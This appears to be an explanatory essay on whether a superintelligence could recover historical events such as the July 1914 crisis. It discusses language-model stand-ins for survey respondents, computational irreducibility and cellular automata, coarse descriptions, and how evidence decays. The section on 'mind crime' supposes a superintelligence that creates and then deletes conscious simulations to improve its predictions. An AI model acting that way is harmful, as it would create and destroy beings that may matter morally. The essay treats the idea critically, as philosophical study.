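Researchers have also begun to use language models in place of real people in surveys and experiments. These simulations are less detailed than a simulated brain but much more detailed than a simulated household that follows a few rules. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as the person interviewed might.

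On a standard social survey, the model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When the same participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only about 81% of their answers. To account for this inconsistency, Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported that the model reproduced participants' answers about 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves.

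A larger test found weaker results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies on members of an American survey panel and on language models that had detailed information about each of them. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and the models' answers averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The models' answers also varied less than people's did.

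High accuracy and low correlation can go together. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a program that always answers "agree" will be right 80% of the time without identifying any differences between people. That might be good enough for a question about general patterns. But to judge whether German leaders would have looked for another pretext for war, one would need to know how those men differed from other people in their position.

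Nobody can interview the leaders for two hours. A language model could work from their letters and speeches, but most models were also trained on accounts of how the crisis ended, so a good match with what the leaders did might come from the training data. The evidence so far suggests that such models can stand in for groups on some questions but are unreliable for individuals, though better models may change that.

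### When a model of a person becomes a person

As a model of a minister gets more accurate, it may become a mind. A table of the probabilities that he votes for or against a bill is not a mind. A working neuron-by-neuron copy of his brain would be one if computers can be conscious, as the idea of an ancestor simulation assumes. Nobody knows where between these two a model would become a mind.

Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), argues that an AI could move from inference to simulation without intending to. He compares predicting people with predicting the planets. Early astronomers described the planets with cycles that looked nothing like the real solar system. Later ones calculated, moment by moment, where each planet would be, so accurately that they deduced Neptune's existence from small irregularities in the path of Uranus. An AI that tried to predict people as accurately might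 end up with models that thought and felt, and that called themselves conscious for much the same reasons as we do.

ABC would make the problem much worse, because it discards most of its runs. Suppose simulators re-ran July 1914 100,000 times, with all of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive in conscious detail, and kept the closest 2%. The 98,000 discarded runs would have contained about 176 trillion people. Simulating only ten ministers in that detail would cut the number to 980,000. Yudkowsky has this kind of case in mind when he asks what would happen if an AI's hypotheses were people "who die when they are disproven".

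Bostrom calls wrongs of this kind "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). In one of his examples, a superintelligence creates enormous numbers of conscious simulations to improve its understanding of human psychology and society, then destroys them once it has nothing more to learn from them.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows whether putting enough averages and probabilities in a model would prevent it from being conscious. A part of a program that represents an average still helps the program work, and the program as a whole might be conscious. If he is right, calling a method inference would not make it safe, because a reasoner that worked out a minister's thoughts one after another might be doing much of what the minister's brain did.

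As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposes a test called a nonperson predicate, which an AI would apply to a model before running it. The test must return 1 for every person but may return 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that the model isn't a person, while a 1 means only that it might be. A test that returned 0 only for programs simpler than a pocket calculator would be safe but almost useless. Yudkowsky writes that he doesn't have a much better one.

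Building such a test is difficult partly because the test itself must be harmless. LessWrong commenter bogdan butnaru points out that examining a model must not involve a mind crime, as it would if the test ran the model to see what happened. Another commenter asked whether an AI could still reason abstractly about what a forbidden model would do. That might be possible, but the reasoning would have to pass the test too.

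This gives a superintelligence that cares about such minds a reason to prefer coarser methods. If a model of households or voting habits answers a question as well as a model of brains, using the coarser model would avoid the risk of creating people who suffer and are then deleted. A superintelligence might even accept a somewhat worse answer to avoid that risk. Chalmers argues that simulated beings could matter morally as much as we do, and his list of "sim blockers" includes the possibility that simulators will avoid creating conscious beings. But he thinks we can't know that this or any other blocker will stop such simulations.

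Some simulators might have no scruples, and others might think the benefits justified the harm. White (2015) argues in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization* that a civilisation like ours may need large, psychologically realistic simulations of society to avoid destroying itself. If so, there would be moral reasons both for and against running them. Yudkowsky accepts that the future might outweigh the deaths of a few trillion simulated people, but insists that their deaths would still be a very great wrong.

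A moral objection to detailed simulation doesn't show that coarser methods work. Doctors could learn a great deal about a dangerous disease by infecting people without their consent. They rightly study existing patients instead, but refusing to infect people doesn't make those patients' records more informative. Likewise, a superintelligence that refused to simulate the Kaiser's mind might have to give a wider range for the probability of war by 1920. The range wouldn't need to be wider if his choices depended only on things a coarser model could capture, such as the state of his army and what he believed about Britain.

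## Whether computational irreducibility rules out shortcuts

A coarse model of the Kaiser's government would be useful only if it still led to the right answer despite leaving out detail. If the July crisis was computationally irreducible, calculating its exact course from its starting point would take about as much computation as simulating it step by step. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, came up with the idea of computational irreducibility while studying some of the simplest possible programs.

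### A row of black and white cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, that changes in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives the next colour for each combination, so there are 2^8, or 256, rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255. Under rule 110, for example, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black.

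If we draw each new row beneath the last, we get roughly four kinds of picture. Some soon become uniform, some settle into a repeating pattern, some look random, and some, including the one from rule 110, mix order with disorder. Wolfram claims that for many rules of the last two kinds, nobody can find the outcome faster than by running the automaton. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) quotes his statement that predicting an irreducible system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". The claim covers every observer, including a superintelligence.

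Wolfram bases computational irreducibility on what he calls the principle of computational equivalence. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he describes everything that happens as a computation, and argues that a mind trying to predict a system is also doing a computation, which is at most as sophisticated as the system's. The mind would have to be "infinitely smarter" than the system to jump straight to the outcome. He concludes that AI will never solve all of science.

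Wolfram still thinks that science can make progress, because every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that we can predict with limited effort. AI might find pockets that people have missed. He suspects that this has happened with protein folding, where neural networks often predict a protein's shape quite well, although nobody could practically calculate it from basic physics. He adds that biologists want only the general shape and main features, not the exact position of every atom.

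### A network that tried to jump ahead

Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts in a cellular automaton. His network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and he trained it on 32 million example pictures of how one automaton developed on a row 64 cells wide. The network had to predict the bottom half of each picture from the top half.

When he tried the network on new starting rows, it usually got simple patterns right. With complicated patterns, it often got the general look right but not the details, and small errors made everything after them worse. More training helped, though he thought further gains would probably be small. He couldn't rule out more sudden improvements like those he had sometimes seen during training.

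This is only weak evidence that the automaton is irreducible. The network was about 1/16,000 the size of talkie, the language model trained on pre-1931 text. Its training examples covered about one in every 580 billion of the 2^64 possible starting rows. The network also had to learn from pictures alone, whereas a mathematician who knew the rule could look for structure in it.

Another experiment in the same essay gives a stronger reason for doubt. Wolfram trained small networks on part of a curve like the one traced by a weight bobbing on a spring. They reproduced that part fairly well but failed to continue it. A simple formula gives the position of an ideal weight at any later time, so their failure didn't show that no shortcut existed. Yet when a network did badly at the three-body problem, the problem of predicting how three objects move under one another's gravity, he counted the failure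 as evidence of irreducibility. That failure, too, might only mean that the network was bad at finding a shortcut.

### Two hidden shortcuts

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses bacteria to show how much work a shortcut can save. One bacterium divides in two, its descendants do the same in every generation, and none of them die. To count them after 30 generations, we could add one for every bacterium that divides. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^29 additions, which comes to 2^30 − 1, or about 1.07 billion. We could instead double the total 30 times. Or we could use the formula 2^30, which takes six multiplications:

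- 2 × 2 = 4
- 4 × 2 = 8
- 8 × 4 = 32
- 32 × 32 = 1,024
- 1,024 × 32 = 32,768
- 32,768 × 32,768 = 1,073,741,824

Repeated doubling still goes through every generation, while the formula goes straight to the last one.

The formula works because every bacterium does the same thing. If each had a 10% chance of dying before it could divide, a simple formula would still give the average number after 30 generations, which is (0.9 × 2)^30, or about 45.5 million. But we couldn't use it to work out which bacteria had died.

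The shortcut in rule 90 is harder to see. Under this rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and otherwise turns white. A single black cell grows into a pattern of triangles inside triangles. Finding the colour of a cell after a million steps seems to require about a trillion updates.

However, the pattern is the same as that of the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. A sum of two numbers is odd only when exactly one of them is odd, so colouring odd numbers black and even numbers white gives the rule 90 pattern. The numbers in each row correspond to every second cell of the automaton, and the cells between them are white.

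If we count from zero, the number at position m in row t is t!/(m!(t − m)!). It is odd exactly when t, written in binary, has a 1 in every place where m has a 1. In binary, 20 is 10100, or 16 + 4. Only positions 0, 4, 16 and 20 pass this test, so four cells are black after 20 steps. A million has seven 1s in binary, so 2^7 = 128 cells are black after a million steps. We can check any cell in that row by comparing two binary numbers of at most 20 digits.

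The shortcut also works when several cells start out black. Each of them produces its own pattern, and a cell is black if it is black in an odd number of these patterns.

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses rule 90 as his example of a rule that produces random-looking patterns. An observer who saw only such a pattern might easily conclude, wrongly, that it had no shortcut. The apparent complexity of the July crisis is likewise a poor reason to call it irreducible.

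### What mathematicians have proved

Some computations have no large shortcut. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that a computer can solve some problems in a given number of steps but not in substantially fewer. It is hard to show that a particular process has no large shortcut.

The halting problem is less helpful here than one might expect. The problem is to find a checker that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. For any proposed checker, a programmer could write a program that applies the checker to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "it stops" and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

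Rice's theorem extends the result to every other property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none have. Any checker that always gives an answer will be wrong about some program. But it needn't be wrong about most programs, or about the ones that interest us. For example, anyone can tell what a program will do if its only instruction is to print the word "war".

A time limit also removes the problem. We can find out whether a program prints "war" in its first million steps by running it for a million steps, even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever print it. The question about a failed assassination only covers events up to 1920, so neither theorem rules out an answer, although the calculation might be very long.

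A more relevant result is Matthew Cook's proof that rule 110 is universal, which means that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, adds that it can do so efficiently, and cites a 2006 paper by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods on the P-completeness of rule 110.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P-complete problems are the ones in P that seem hardest to speed up by dividing the work among many processors. Half a million processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. If a comparable speed-up were possible for rule 110, it would be possible for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt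 this, though nobody has disproved it.

With one processor for each cell, a million steps of rule 110 take a million rounds. If the experts are right, extra processors could not cut this to a few hundred or a few thousand rounds for every starting row, though they might still save a smaller share of the time. Some starting rows are easy, such as an entirely white row, which stays white forever.

If European history resembled rule 110, a superintelligence with a huge number of processors could run 10,000 versions of 1914 side by side. But it couldn't finish any single version quickly by computing all the days at once.

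### From cells to societies

Nobody has proved that human history resembles rule 110. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Wolfram conjectures that every cellular automaton is universal unless it settles down or repeats itself, and extends this conjecture to natural processes. Mathematicians have proved universality for only a few automata. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), a paper on the regulation of quantum technologies, warns against treating a legal system as an automaton or assuming that anybody has shown systems of regulation to be irreducible.

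Still, a society whose members follow simple routines isn't necessarily predictable. Noronha combined three rules that each produce only frozen or repeating patterns. He assigned rule 36 to the first cell, rule 37 to the second and rule 5 to the third, and repeated this order along the row. If we represent each cell of rule 110 by a block of three cells, three steps of the mixture reproduce one step of rule 110 exactly, so the mixture is universal. Over 90% of random starting rows settled into this behaviour. Similarly, a foreign ministry full of clerks with simple duties might do something that nobody could predict from the duties alone.

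The comparison has limits, because errors disrupt a computation. According to Noronha, a stretch of L blocks will stay free of lasting errors only if each cell's chance of flipping at random in a given step is below about 0.16/L². For 1,000 blocks, this allows about one flip for every six million cell updates. Governments are much less reliable than that, since clerks misread telegrams and ministers change their minds. This weakens the argument that a government behaves like a universal computer, although it doesn't make the government more predictable.

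Some critics go too far in the other direction and argue that irreducibility reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) draws this conclusion from the air in a room, whose molecules move chaotically even though the ideal gas law relates their pressure, volume and temperature in one short equation. That conclusion fits the gas, but a better choice of variables would not overturn the results about rule 110, because those results concern the exact colours of its cells, which cannot be worked out from an average.

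### How exact a prediction has to be

Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several things Wolfram might mean and argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only if we demand answers for all cases, over unlimited time, or with perfect precision and certainty. Scientists never meet these standards, so he thinks an irreducible process can still be predictable in every sense that matters to them.

If irreducibility comes from the halting problem, it rules out any single method that works for every process. Scientists could still have many methods that each work for a wide range of processes.

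Irreducibility might instead mean that no other method's work grows more slowly than simulation's as the process gets longer. But this applies only to very long processes, and a method that is slower for those can be faster for short ones. In one of Tabatabaei Ghomi's examples, counting bacteria one by one is faster than a cumbersome version of the doubling method for up to about ten generations.

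Others define irreducible processes as those whose outcomes are NP-hard to predict. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem exactly. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every town in a set once and returns to the start. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10^62 centuries to solve it for 100 towns. He replies that people can quickly find routes that are nearly the shortest.

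He could have made the stronger reply that the estimate assumes somebody checks every route, which mathematicians don't have to do. In 2006 a team found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. A problem can be very hard in general and still have many large cases that a clever reasoner can solve exactly.

The argument works well for questions whose answers are probabilities. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with the Brier score, which measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from what happened. In his version, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who is right on 60% of days gets 0.48 if she always claims to be 60% confident, but 0.66 if she always claims to be 90% confident. A superintelligence that gave a well-judged probability of war by 1920 would have answered well even if it couldn't describe a single day of the crisis.

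But he shows only that irreducibility doesn't rule out good approximations, not that they always exist. Computer scientists have proved that when the distances in the travelling salesman problem can be arbitrary numbers, no fast method can guarantee a route within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless fast exact methods also exist. Some answers are also useless unless they are exact. For example, a nearly correct reconstruction of an official's sentence is little help to a historian who wants to know whether the official said "now" or "not now".

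### What a coarse description keeps

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler descriptions of cellular automata. They divided a row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one coarse cell, whose colour kept only some of the information about the block. They then looked for a new rule that would predict the coarse cells without using the original ones. For a rule A and a coarse rule B, this requires

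P(A^N(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are neighbouring blocks, P turns a block into a coarse cell, and A^N means N steps of rule A. The left side is the result of running the detailed automaton and then simplifying, while the right side is the result of simplifying first and then running the coarse rule for one step. If the two sides are equal for every possible set of blocks, anyone who wants only the coarse result can skip the detailed run.

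Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, including rule 110. They did not know whether the other 16 had none or their computers were too slow to find them. They concluded that irreducible systems can be predictable at a coarse level of detail.

How far this helps depends on what we can learn from the coarse descriptions. Israeli and Goldenfeld give several examples in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

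| Original automaton | Coarse description | What it can tell us |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | Marks one particular pattern of five cells | The pattern never appears after the first row |
| Rule 110 | Merges two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells | Almost everything, but it is still hard to predict |
| Rule 146 | Marks blocks of three black cells | How large black regions shrink |
| Rule 184, a simple model of traffic | Counts the cars in each pair of cells | Where there are traffic jams |
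| A universal automaton with 14 colours | Sorts pairs of cells into four kinds | Where three kinds of lasting structure are |

The first example is nearly worthless. Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so a coarse description that marks only this sequence is blank after one step. Predicting that blank is like predicting that nobody in July 1914 will send an email, which is certain to be right but tells us nothing about the crisis. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this behaviour trivial. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes the example much more generously, as showing that rule 110 becomes "a much simpler predictable system". Tabatabaei Ghomi also relies on it, but it supports his argument less than he suggests.

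Rule 146 is more encouraging. It produces random-looking patterns, but a solid black region loses one cell from each end at every step. A region of 300 black cells therefore lasts 150 steps, and we can work this out without knowing the patterns around it. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small detail in a starting row and found that the difference spread without limit, but the coarse description stayed exactly the same. However, nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof for only one elementary rule, rule 110.

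The automaton with 14 colours is universal, so its full behaviour is as complicated as any computer's, yet we can still predict something visible about it from a coarse description. But that description covers only structures that don't move. A historian could similarly predict that the Alps would still separate Italy from Austria in August 1914, which would help in planning a campaign but not in judging whether there would be one.

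Finding good coarse descriptions also takes skill. With blocks of seven cells, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 ways to assign black or white to the possible blocks, and checking them all at one per millisecond would take more than 10^27 years. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) completed the search on an ordinary laptop by abandoning each group of assignments as soon as it led to a contradiction. They found 56 simplifications that the earlier search had missed. A superintelligence might find many more, but nobody could know beforehand whether any of them would answer the question at hand.

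The same test applies to a coarse description of Europe. Suppose the description records only which armies have mobilised. Two versions of Europe could then have the same description on 28 July 1914 even if German leaders expect Britain to stay out in one and to fight in the other. If the first version is much more likely to go to war, the description leaves out something needed to predict whether war breaks out. We could add the leaders' belief about Britain and test the description again. If it kept failing until it included most of what was in the leaders' brains, a coarse model would save very little computation.

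### Outcomes that left records

Computational irreducibility concerns the work of computing an outcome from a starting point. Historians often don't need to compute the outcome, because it left a record. Suppose a researcher runs rule 110 for a million steps and photographs the last row. Working out one cell of that row from the first row could take about a trillion updates, but anyone with the photograph can look at the cell. Likewise, nobody needs to simulate the July crisis to learn whether Germany declared war on Russia.

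Records made along the way are useful too. If the researcher also photographed every thousandth row, we could find a cell at step 500,700 by starting from the photograph of step 500,000. This would take 490,000 updates (700²), compared with about 250 billion from the first row. Dated letters and telegrams give historians similar starting points, though each shows only a small part of Europe.

Working backwards has its own difficulty, because different pasts can lead to the same present. Rule 90 is easy to predict, but suppose we have only its latest row, which extends forever in both directions. We can choose any colours for two neighbouring cells in the previous row, and the rule then determines the rest. Those two cells can be coloured in four ways, so every row has four possible predecessors. Ten steps back, there are 4^10, or about a million, possible rows, and we can't work out which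 one occurred, however much computation we use. But if somebody had recorded the colours of two neighbouring cells at every step, we could recover every row exactly.

Inferring the past can take a great deal of computation, even when each step forwards is easy to compute and only one past fits the evidence. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the result.

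### What this means for 1914

The main obstacle to recovering the unrecorded conversation is that nobody knows the state of the two officials' brains when they began to talk. Irreducibility is a smaller obstacle. If they talked for half an hour, simulating both brains would take 3.6 × 10^20 operations, using Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17 operations a second for a brain. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second could do that in six minutes, even without a shortcut.

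The question of how often rival alliances slide into war depends least on exact detail. The answer is a frequency, which a method can get right while getting many individual crises wrong. Researchers would still have to find a coarse description that includes whatever makes some crises more dangerous than others.

An approximate method can also answer questions about causes. If a belief that Britain would stay out raised the probability of war from 35% to 80%, a method that was off by five percentage points on each estimate would still show that the belief mattered a great deal. But the method must correctly predict what happens when the belief changes, and a description that merely fits the real crisis may not.

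Irreducibility matters most when asking whether war would have broken out if the archduke had survived, because there are no records of that history. A superintelligence would have to reason forwards from June 1914, and it might find that every possible history from that point was irreducible. It could still have a shortcut to the probability of war, much as we can work out how often a fair coin will land heads without predicting any single toss. Nobody has found such a shortcut for European politics or proved that none exists.

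If a superintelligence thought it had found a coarse method that could replace detailed simulation, it could test that method on crises whose outcomes historians know. If there were too few such crises, it might have to run some detailed simulations and check whether the coarse method gave the same frequencies of outcomes.

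## How much evidence about the past survives

A superintelligence would need records of past crises to test a coarse method on them, and it would need records to learn nearly anything else about history. Philosophers disagree about how much evidence to expect. Some think almost every event leaves far more traces than are needed to establish that it happened. Others point to processes that destroy evidence beyond recovery.

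### Fingerprints on the button

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) imagines that President Nixon presses the button for a nuclear attack, but a tiny miracle makes the signal vanish on its way to the rockets. There is no war, yet Nixon has left a fingerprint on the button, a click on a tape and a slightly warmer wire. He is trembling, and there is less gin in his bottle. Light carrying an image of his finger has left through the window. To make the world exactly as if he had never touched the button, a second miracle would have to undo all these effects, each in a different way.

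Lewis suggests that an "asymmetry of overdetermination" explains why the future depends on the present in a way that the past does not. A determinant of a fact is a minimal set of conditions that, given the laws of nature, guarantees it. An event seldom has more than one determinant before it happens, though two bullets may pierce a victim's heart at once. Afterwards it has a great many, because many separate combinations of traces would each guarantee that it took place. Somebody could fake a single trace, but a combination might also include signs that nobody had the means to fake it.

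If Lewis is right, the world after July 1914 contained many sets of traces, each enough to determine what the two officials said in their unrecorded conversation. He concedes that most traces are too small, too scattered or too complicated for any "human detective" to read. His argument requires only that the traces exist, but a historian has to be able to read them. A superintelligence might read some that humans can't.

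Others are out of reach for any mind. Light that left the officials' window in 1914 is now about 112 light-years away, and nothing can catch up with it. Their voices are almost as hard to recover. In 1837 the mathematician Charles Babbage suggested that the movements of air particles permanently record every word anyone has spoken. But a conversation from 1914 is now a minute change in the motion of molecules throughout the atmosphere. To recover the words, a superintelligence would have to measure those molecules with extraordinary precision, along with everything that has disturbed them since.

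Lewis assumed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic, allowed that the asymmetry might hold only in our part of the universe, and regretted that he couldn't connect it with entropy, the physical measure of disorder. A later paper on that connection, *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that his analysis fails in many ordinary cases that involve irreversible processes, such as cooking an egg.

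### Looking for a smoking gun

A more practical version of the argument relies only on traces that people can find. Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, uses Lewis's asymmetry to explain how geologists and palaeontologists work. A volcanic eruption produces ash, pumice, basalt and gas, and a geologist can tell from a small part of this that there was an eruption. Predicting an eruption is much harder because so many conditions have to be right. Likewise, a murderer could prevent all the traces of his crime by not firing the gun, but once he has fired it, he must remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately to leave no evidence.

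According to Cleland, historical scientists therefore propose several rival explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one of them explains better than the others. Before 1980, scientists had blamed the extinction of the dinosaurs on disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite, among other things. Then they found large amounts of iridium in rock from the time of the extinction. Iridium is rare at the Earth's surface but more common in meteorites and deep inside the Earth, so volcanoes were still a possible source. The same layer contained shocked quartz, in quantities that no known volcanic process could produce. This showed that a large meteorite had struck, but to link it to the extinction, researchers also had to establish that the dinosaurs died out fairly quickly at around the same time.

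Cleland accepts that traces might make a past event highly probable without guaranteeing it. That is enough for her argument, which is only that historical science is no worse than experimental science at testing hypotheses. The hypothetical box of German planning papers would be a smoking gun in this weaker sense, because it would favour one account of the Kaiser's government without proving it.

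Her examples are a less reliable guide to how much of the past we can recover. The meteorite scattered material over the whole planet, while the two officials may have left no more than an empty coffee pot. Any list of examples is also biased toward events that left readable traces, because we can't list the events that left none.

### Copies of copies

The philosopher Derek Turner has emphasised how much evidence about the past gets lost. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015), he borrows an example from Elliott Sober. If someone drops a ball from the rim of a bowl, it comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the rim it started, so nobody can tell from its final position where it began.

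Usually the loss is gradual, and information theory provides a way to measure it. One bit is the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Take the question of whether a certain minister voted for war. A clerk noted the answer, but clerks get such things wrong 10% of the time. Anyone who reads the note can be 90% sure of the answer. The uncertainty that remains, where p is the chance of error, is

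H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 this is about 0.47 bits, so the note has supplied the other 0.53.

Now suppose a second clerk copies the note, also with a 10% chance of error, before it disappears, and other clerks continue the chain in the same way. A second mistake can cancel the first, so the chance that the nth copy is wrong is (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2.

| Copies | Chance that the last copy is wrong | Information it gives about the vote |
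|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 bits |
| 5 | 34% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 49% | 0.0001 bits |

After ten copies, a historian who has only the last one can do little better than toss a coin.

Sober and Steel's *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013) studies this kind of loss in evolution. It uses mathematical results about Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the present one, just as each clerk's copy depends only on the copy before it. According to Turner's summary, one of its conclusions is that information about the past decays exponentially under certain conditions. In the example of the clerks, after many copies, each further copy keeps about 64% of the remaining information. Scientists have to study a real process to find out whether it meets the conditions.

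Some processes also lose information faster than others. Sober and Steel connect the rate of loss with a principle of Darwin's, using a model of a population in which one individual reproduces and another dies at each step. The principle is that useless or harmful similarities are better evidence of common ancestry than similarities that help animals survive. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because streamlining helps them swim, so the resemblance is poor evidence that they share an ancestor. Scholars who compare manuscripts rely on the same idea. Two clerks copying a letter could each know the correct spelling of "Sarajevo", but if their copies share an odd misspelling, one was probably copied from the other or both from a third.

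Sober and Steel also consider lines of descent that branch. More branches can offset the loss if they separate early. If three clerks made independent notes at the meeting, the majority would be right about the vote 97% of the time. It would take about 140 separate chains of ten copies for the majority to be as reliable as one first-hand note, and about 460 for it to be right 99% of the time. But if all the chains began with the same first-hand note, even a million of them could not make the answer more than 90% certain. And if they separated only after the fifth copy, together they could never supply more than the 0.08 bits that copy contained.

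### A ceiling for any method

The limit on branches is an instance of a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be what happened, T the traces that survive, and A any answer that somebody computes from them. If X affects A only through T, then

I(X; A) ≤ I(X; T)

where I(X; T) is the average number of bits that the traces provide about what happened. The answer comes from the traces and perhaps from other ingredients unconnected with the event, such as the random numbers in a simulation. Those ingredients can't reveal anything about the event that the traces didn't.

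T has to include every source of the reasoner's information about the past, including the evidence from which a superintelligence learned what it knows about human beings. If it does, the inequality applies equally to a historian working by hand and to a planet-sized computer.

The surviving evidence limits what anyone can learn about the past, but people may learn much less than that limit allows. A telegram in an unbroken cipher may contain a minister's exact instructions, though nobody can read them. A better codebreaker would learn far more from the same telegram. So our failure to answer a question from the archives doesn't show that the answer isn't there.

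The exact words of the unrecorded conversation would be much harder to recover. Half an hour of talk comes to perhaps 4,500 words, or 25,000 letters. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that a letter of English carries roughly one bit of information once the reader knows what came before it. If German is similar, it would take about 25,000 bits to determine every word. A 500-letter diary entry about the meeting could supply only about 500 of those bits. Even if a superintelligence understood the two men well enough to halve the number of missing bits, it would still be choosing among something like 2^12,000 versions.

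Simulators using approximate Bayesian computation could draw a million fluent conversations from the posterior distribution, all consistent with every document and with both men's characters, but they could not tell which one, if any, took place. A reasoner without simulations would reach the same range of possibilities and be equally unable to choose among them.

Either method could still answer less exact questions. If Serbia came up in 95% of the versions, the officials very probably discussed it. This inference depends on the posterior distribution being right, but nobody has to identify the true version.

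Cleland warns that a computer model can't determine which conditions actually held. Early simulations of "snowball Earth", a period when ice may have covered the planet, indicated that nothing could end the freeze. The modellers had overlooked volcanoes, which would have kept releasing carbon dioxide until the greenhouse effect melted the ice.

The philosopher Adrian Currie has more confidence in simulations. A review of his 2018 book *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports his view that historical scientists can use them to manufacture evidence, much as other scientists do with experiments. This need not conflict with the inequality. As in the invented case of the German army's horses, a simulation can suggest which trace to look for, but the new information comes from looking for it.

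### The colours of dinosaurs

Turner once predicted, based on what scientists then knew about fossils, that future evidence would probably never settle what colour the dinosaurs were. Scientists had known about fossil feathers since 1861, but nobody had suspected that the feathers could reveal their colours.

As a graduate student studying the pigment in squid ink, Jakob Vinther wondered whether melanosomes, the tiny structures that hold pigment, might survive in fossils. The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years* quotes him recalling that "everyone thought I was just going off on a whim", and even his supervisor had doubts. But melanosomes had survived, and because their shape and arrangement are related to colour in living birds, researchers concluded in 2010 that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had a tail with chestnut or reddish-brown stripes.

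Other researchers tested the method. One group heated feathers under pressure to imitate fossilisation and found that the melanosomes shrank. Another studied chicken feathers to learn to tell fossil melanosomes from the marks of microbes. Not every result held up. One team reported that *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers, but a second team used X-rays to look for chemical remains of the pigment across a whole feather and concluded that the feathers were lighter, with black edges and tips.

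Turner admits that he lost his bet. But he doesn't think one success justifies general optimism, partly because each answer raises more detailed questions. For example, we don't know what colour the hatchlings were. Dinosaurs could probably see ultraviolet light, as birds do, so they may have looked quite different to one another than they would have to us.

Turner distinguishes between betting that current methods won't answer a question and betting that no future method will. Only the second kind of bet is very relevant to a superintelligence, whose methods would presumably be far better than ours. Turner thinks some bets of the second kind are safe. He is confident that nobody will ever learn exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid struck, because very few of them became fossils. He is equally confident that nobody will find out whether it rained on a particular spot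 3,000 years ago. The exact words of an unrecorded conversation seem similarly impossible to recover.

Currie is more hopeful. He points out that we can get new traces by digging up more remains, or by improving the theories that connect remains to past events, which is how fossil feathers became evidence of colour. Past events also constrain one another. In *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*, Currie discusses whether sauropods, the huge long-necked dinosaurs, were warm-blooded. Their bones show that they grew from about 5 kilograms to about 50,000 in around 20 years, which seems too fast for a cold-blooded animal. But a warm-blooded animal of that size would have needed, by one estimate, about 237 kilograms of plants a day. Sauropods' long necks let them gather food with little movement, and they didn't stop to chew, which would have helped them eat that much. Evidence about their necks and teeth therefore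 also supports the conclusion that they were warm-blooded.

Historians can use the same kind of reasoning about 1914. If one document showed that an official learned of a secret at three o'clock, and another showed that he had met only his colleague since breakfast, they could infer something about the conversation even though neither document mentions it. A superintelligence could compare every document with every other, which is a good reason to expect it to learn more from the archives than we do. But these comparisons wouldn't raise the limit on what the archives can reveal, because they only bring out information that the documents, taken together, already contain.

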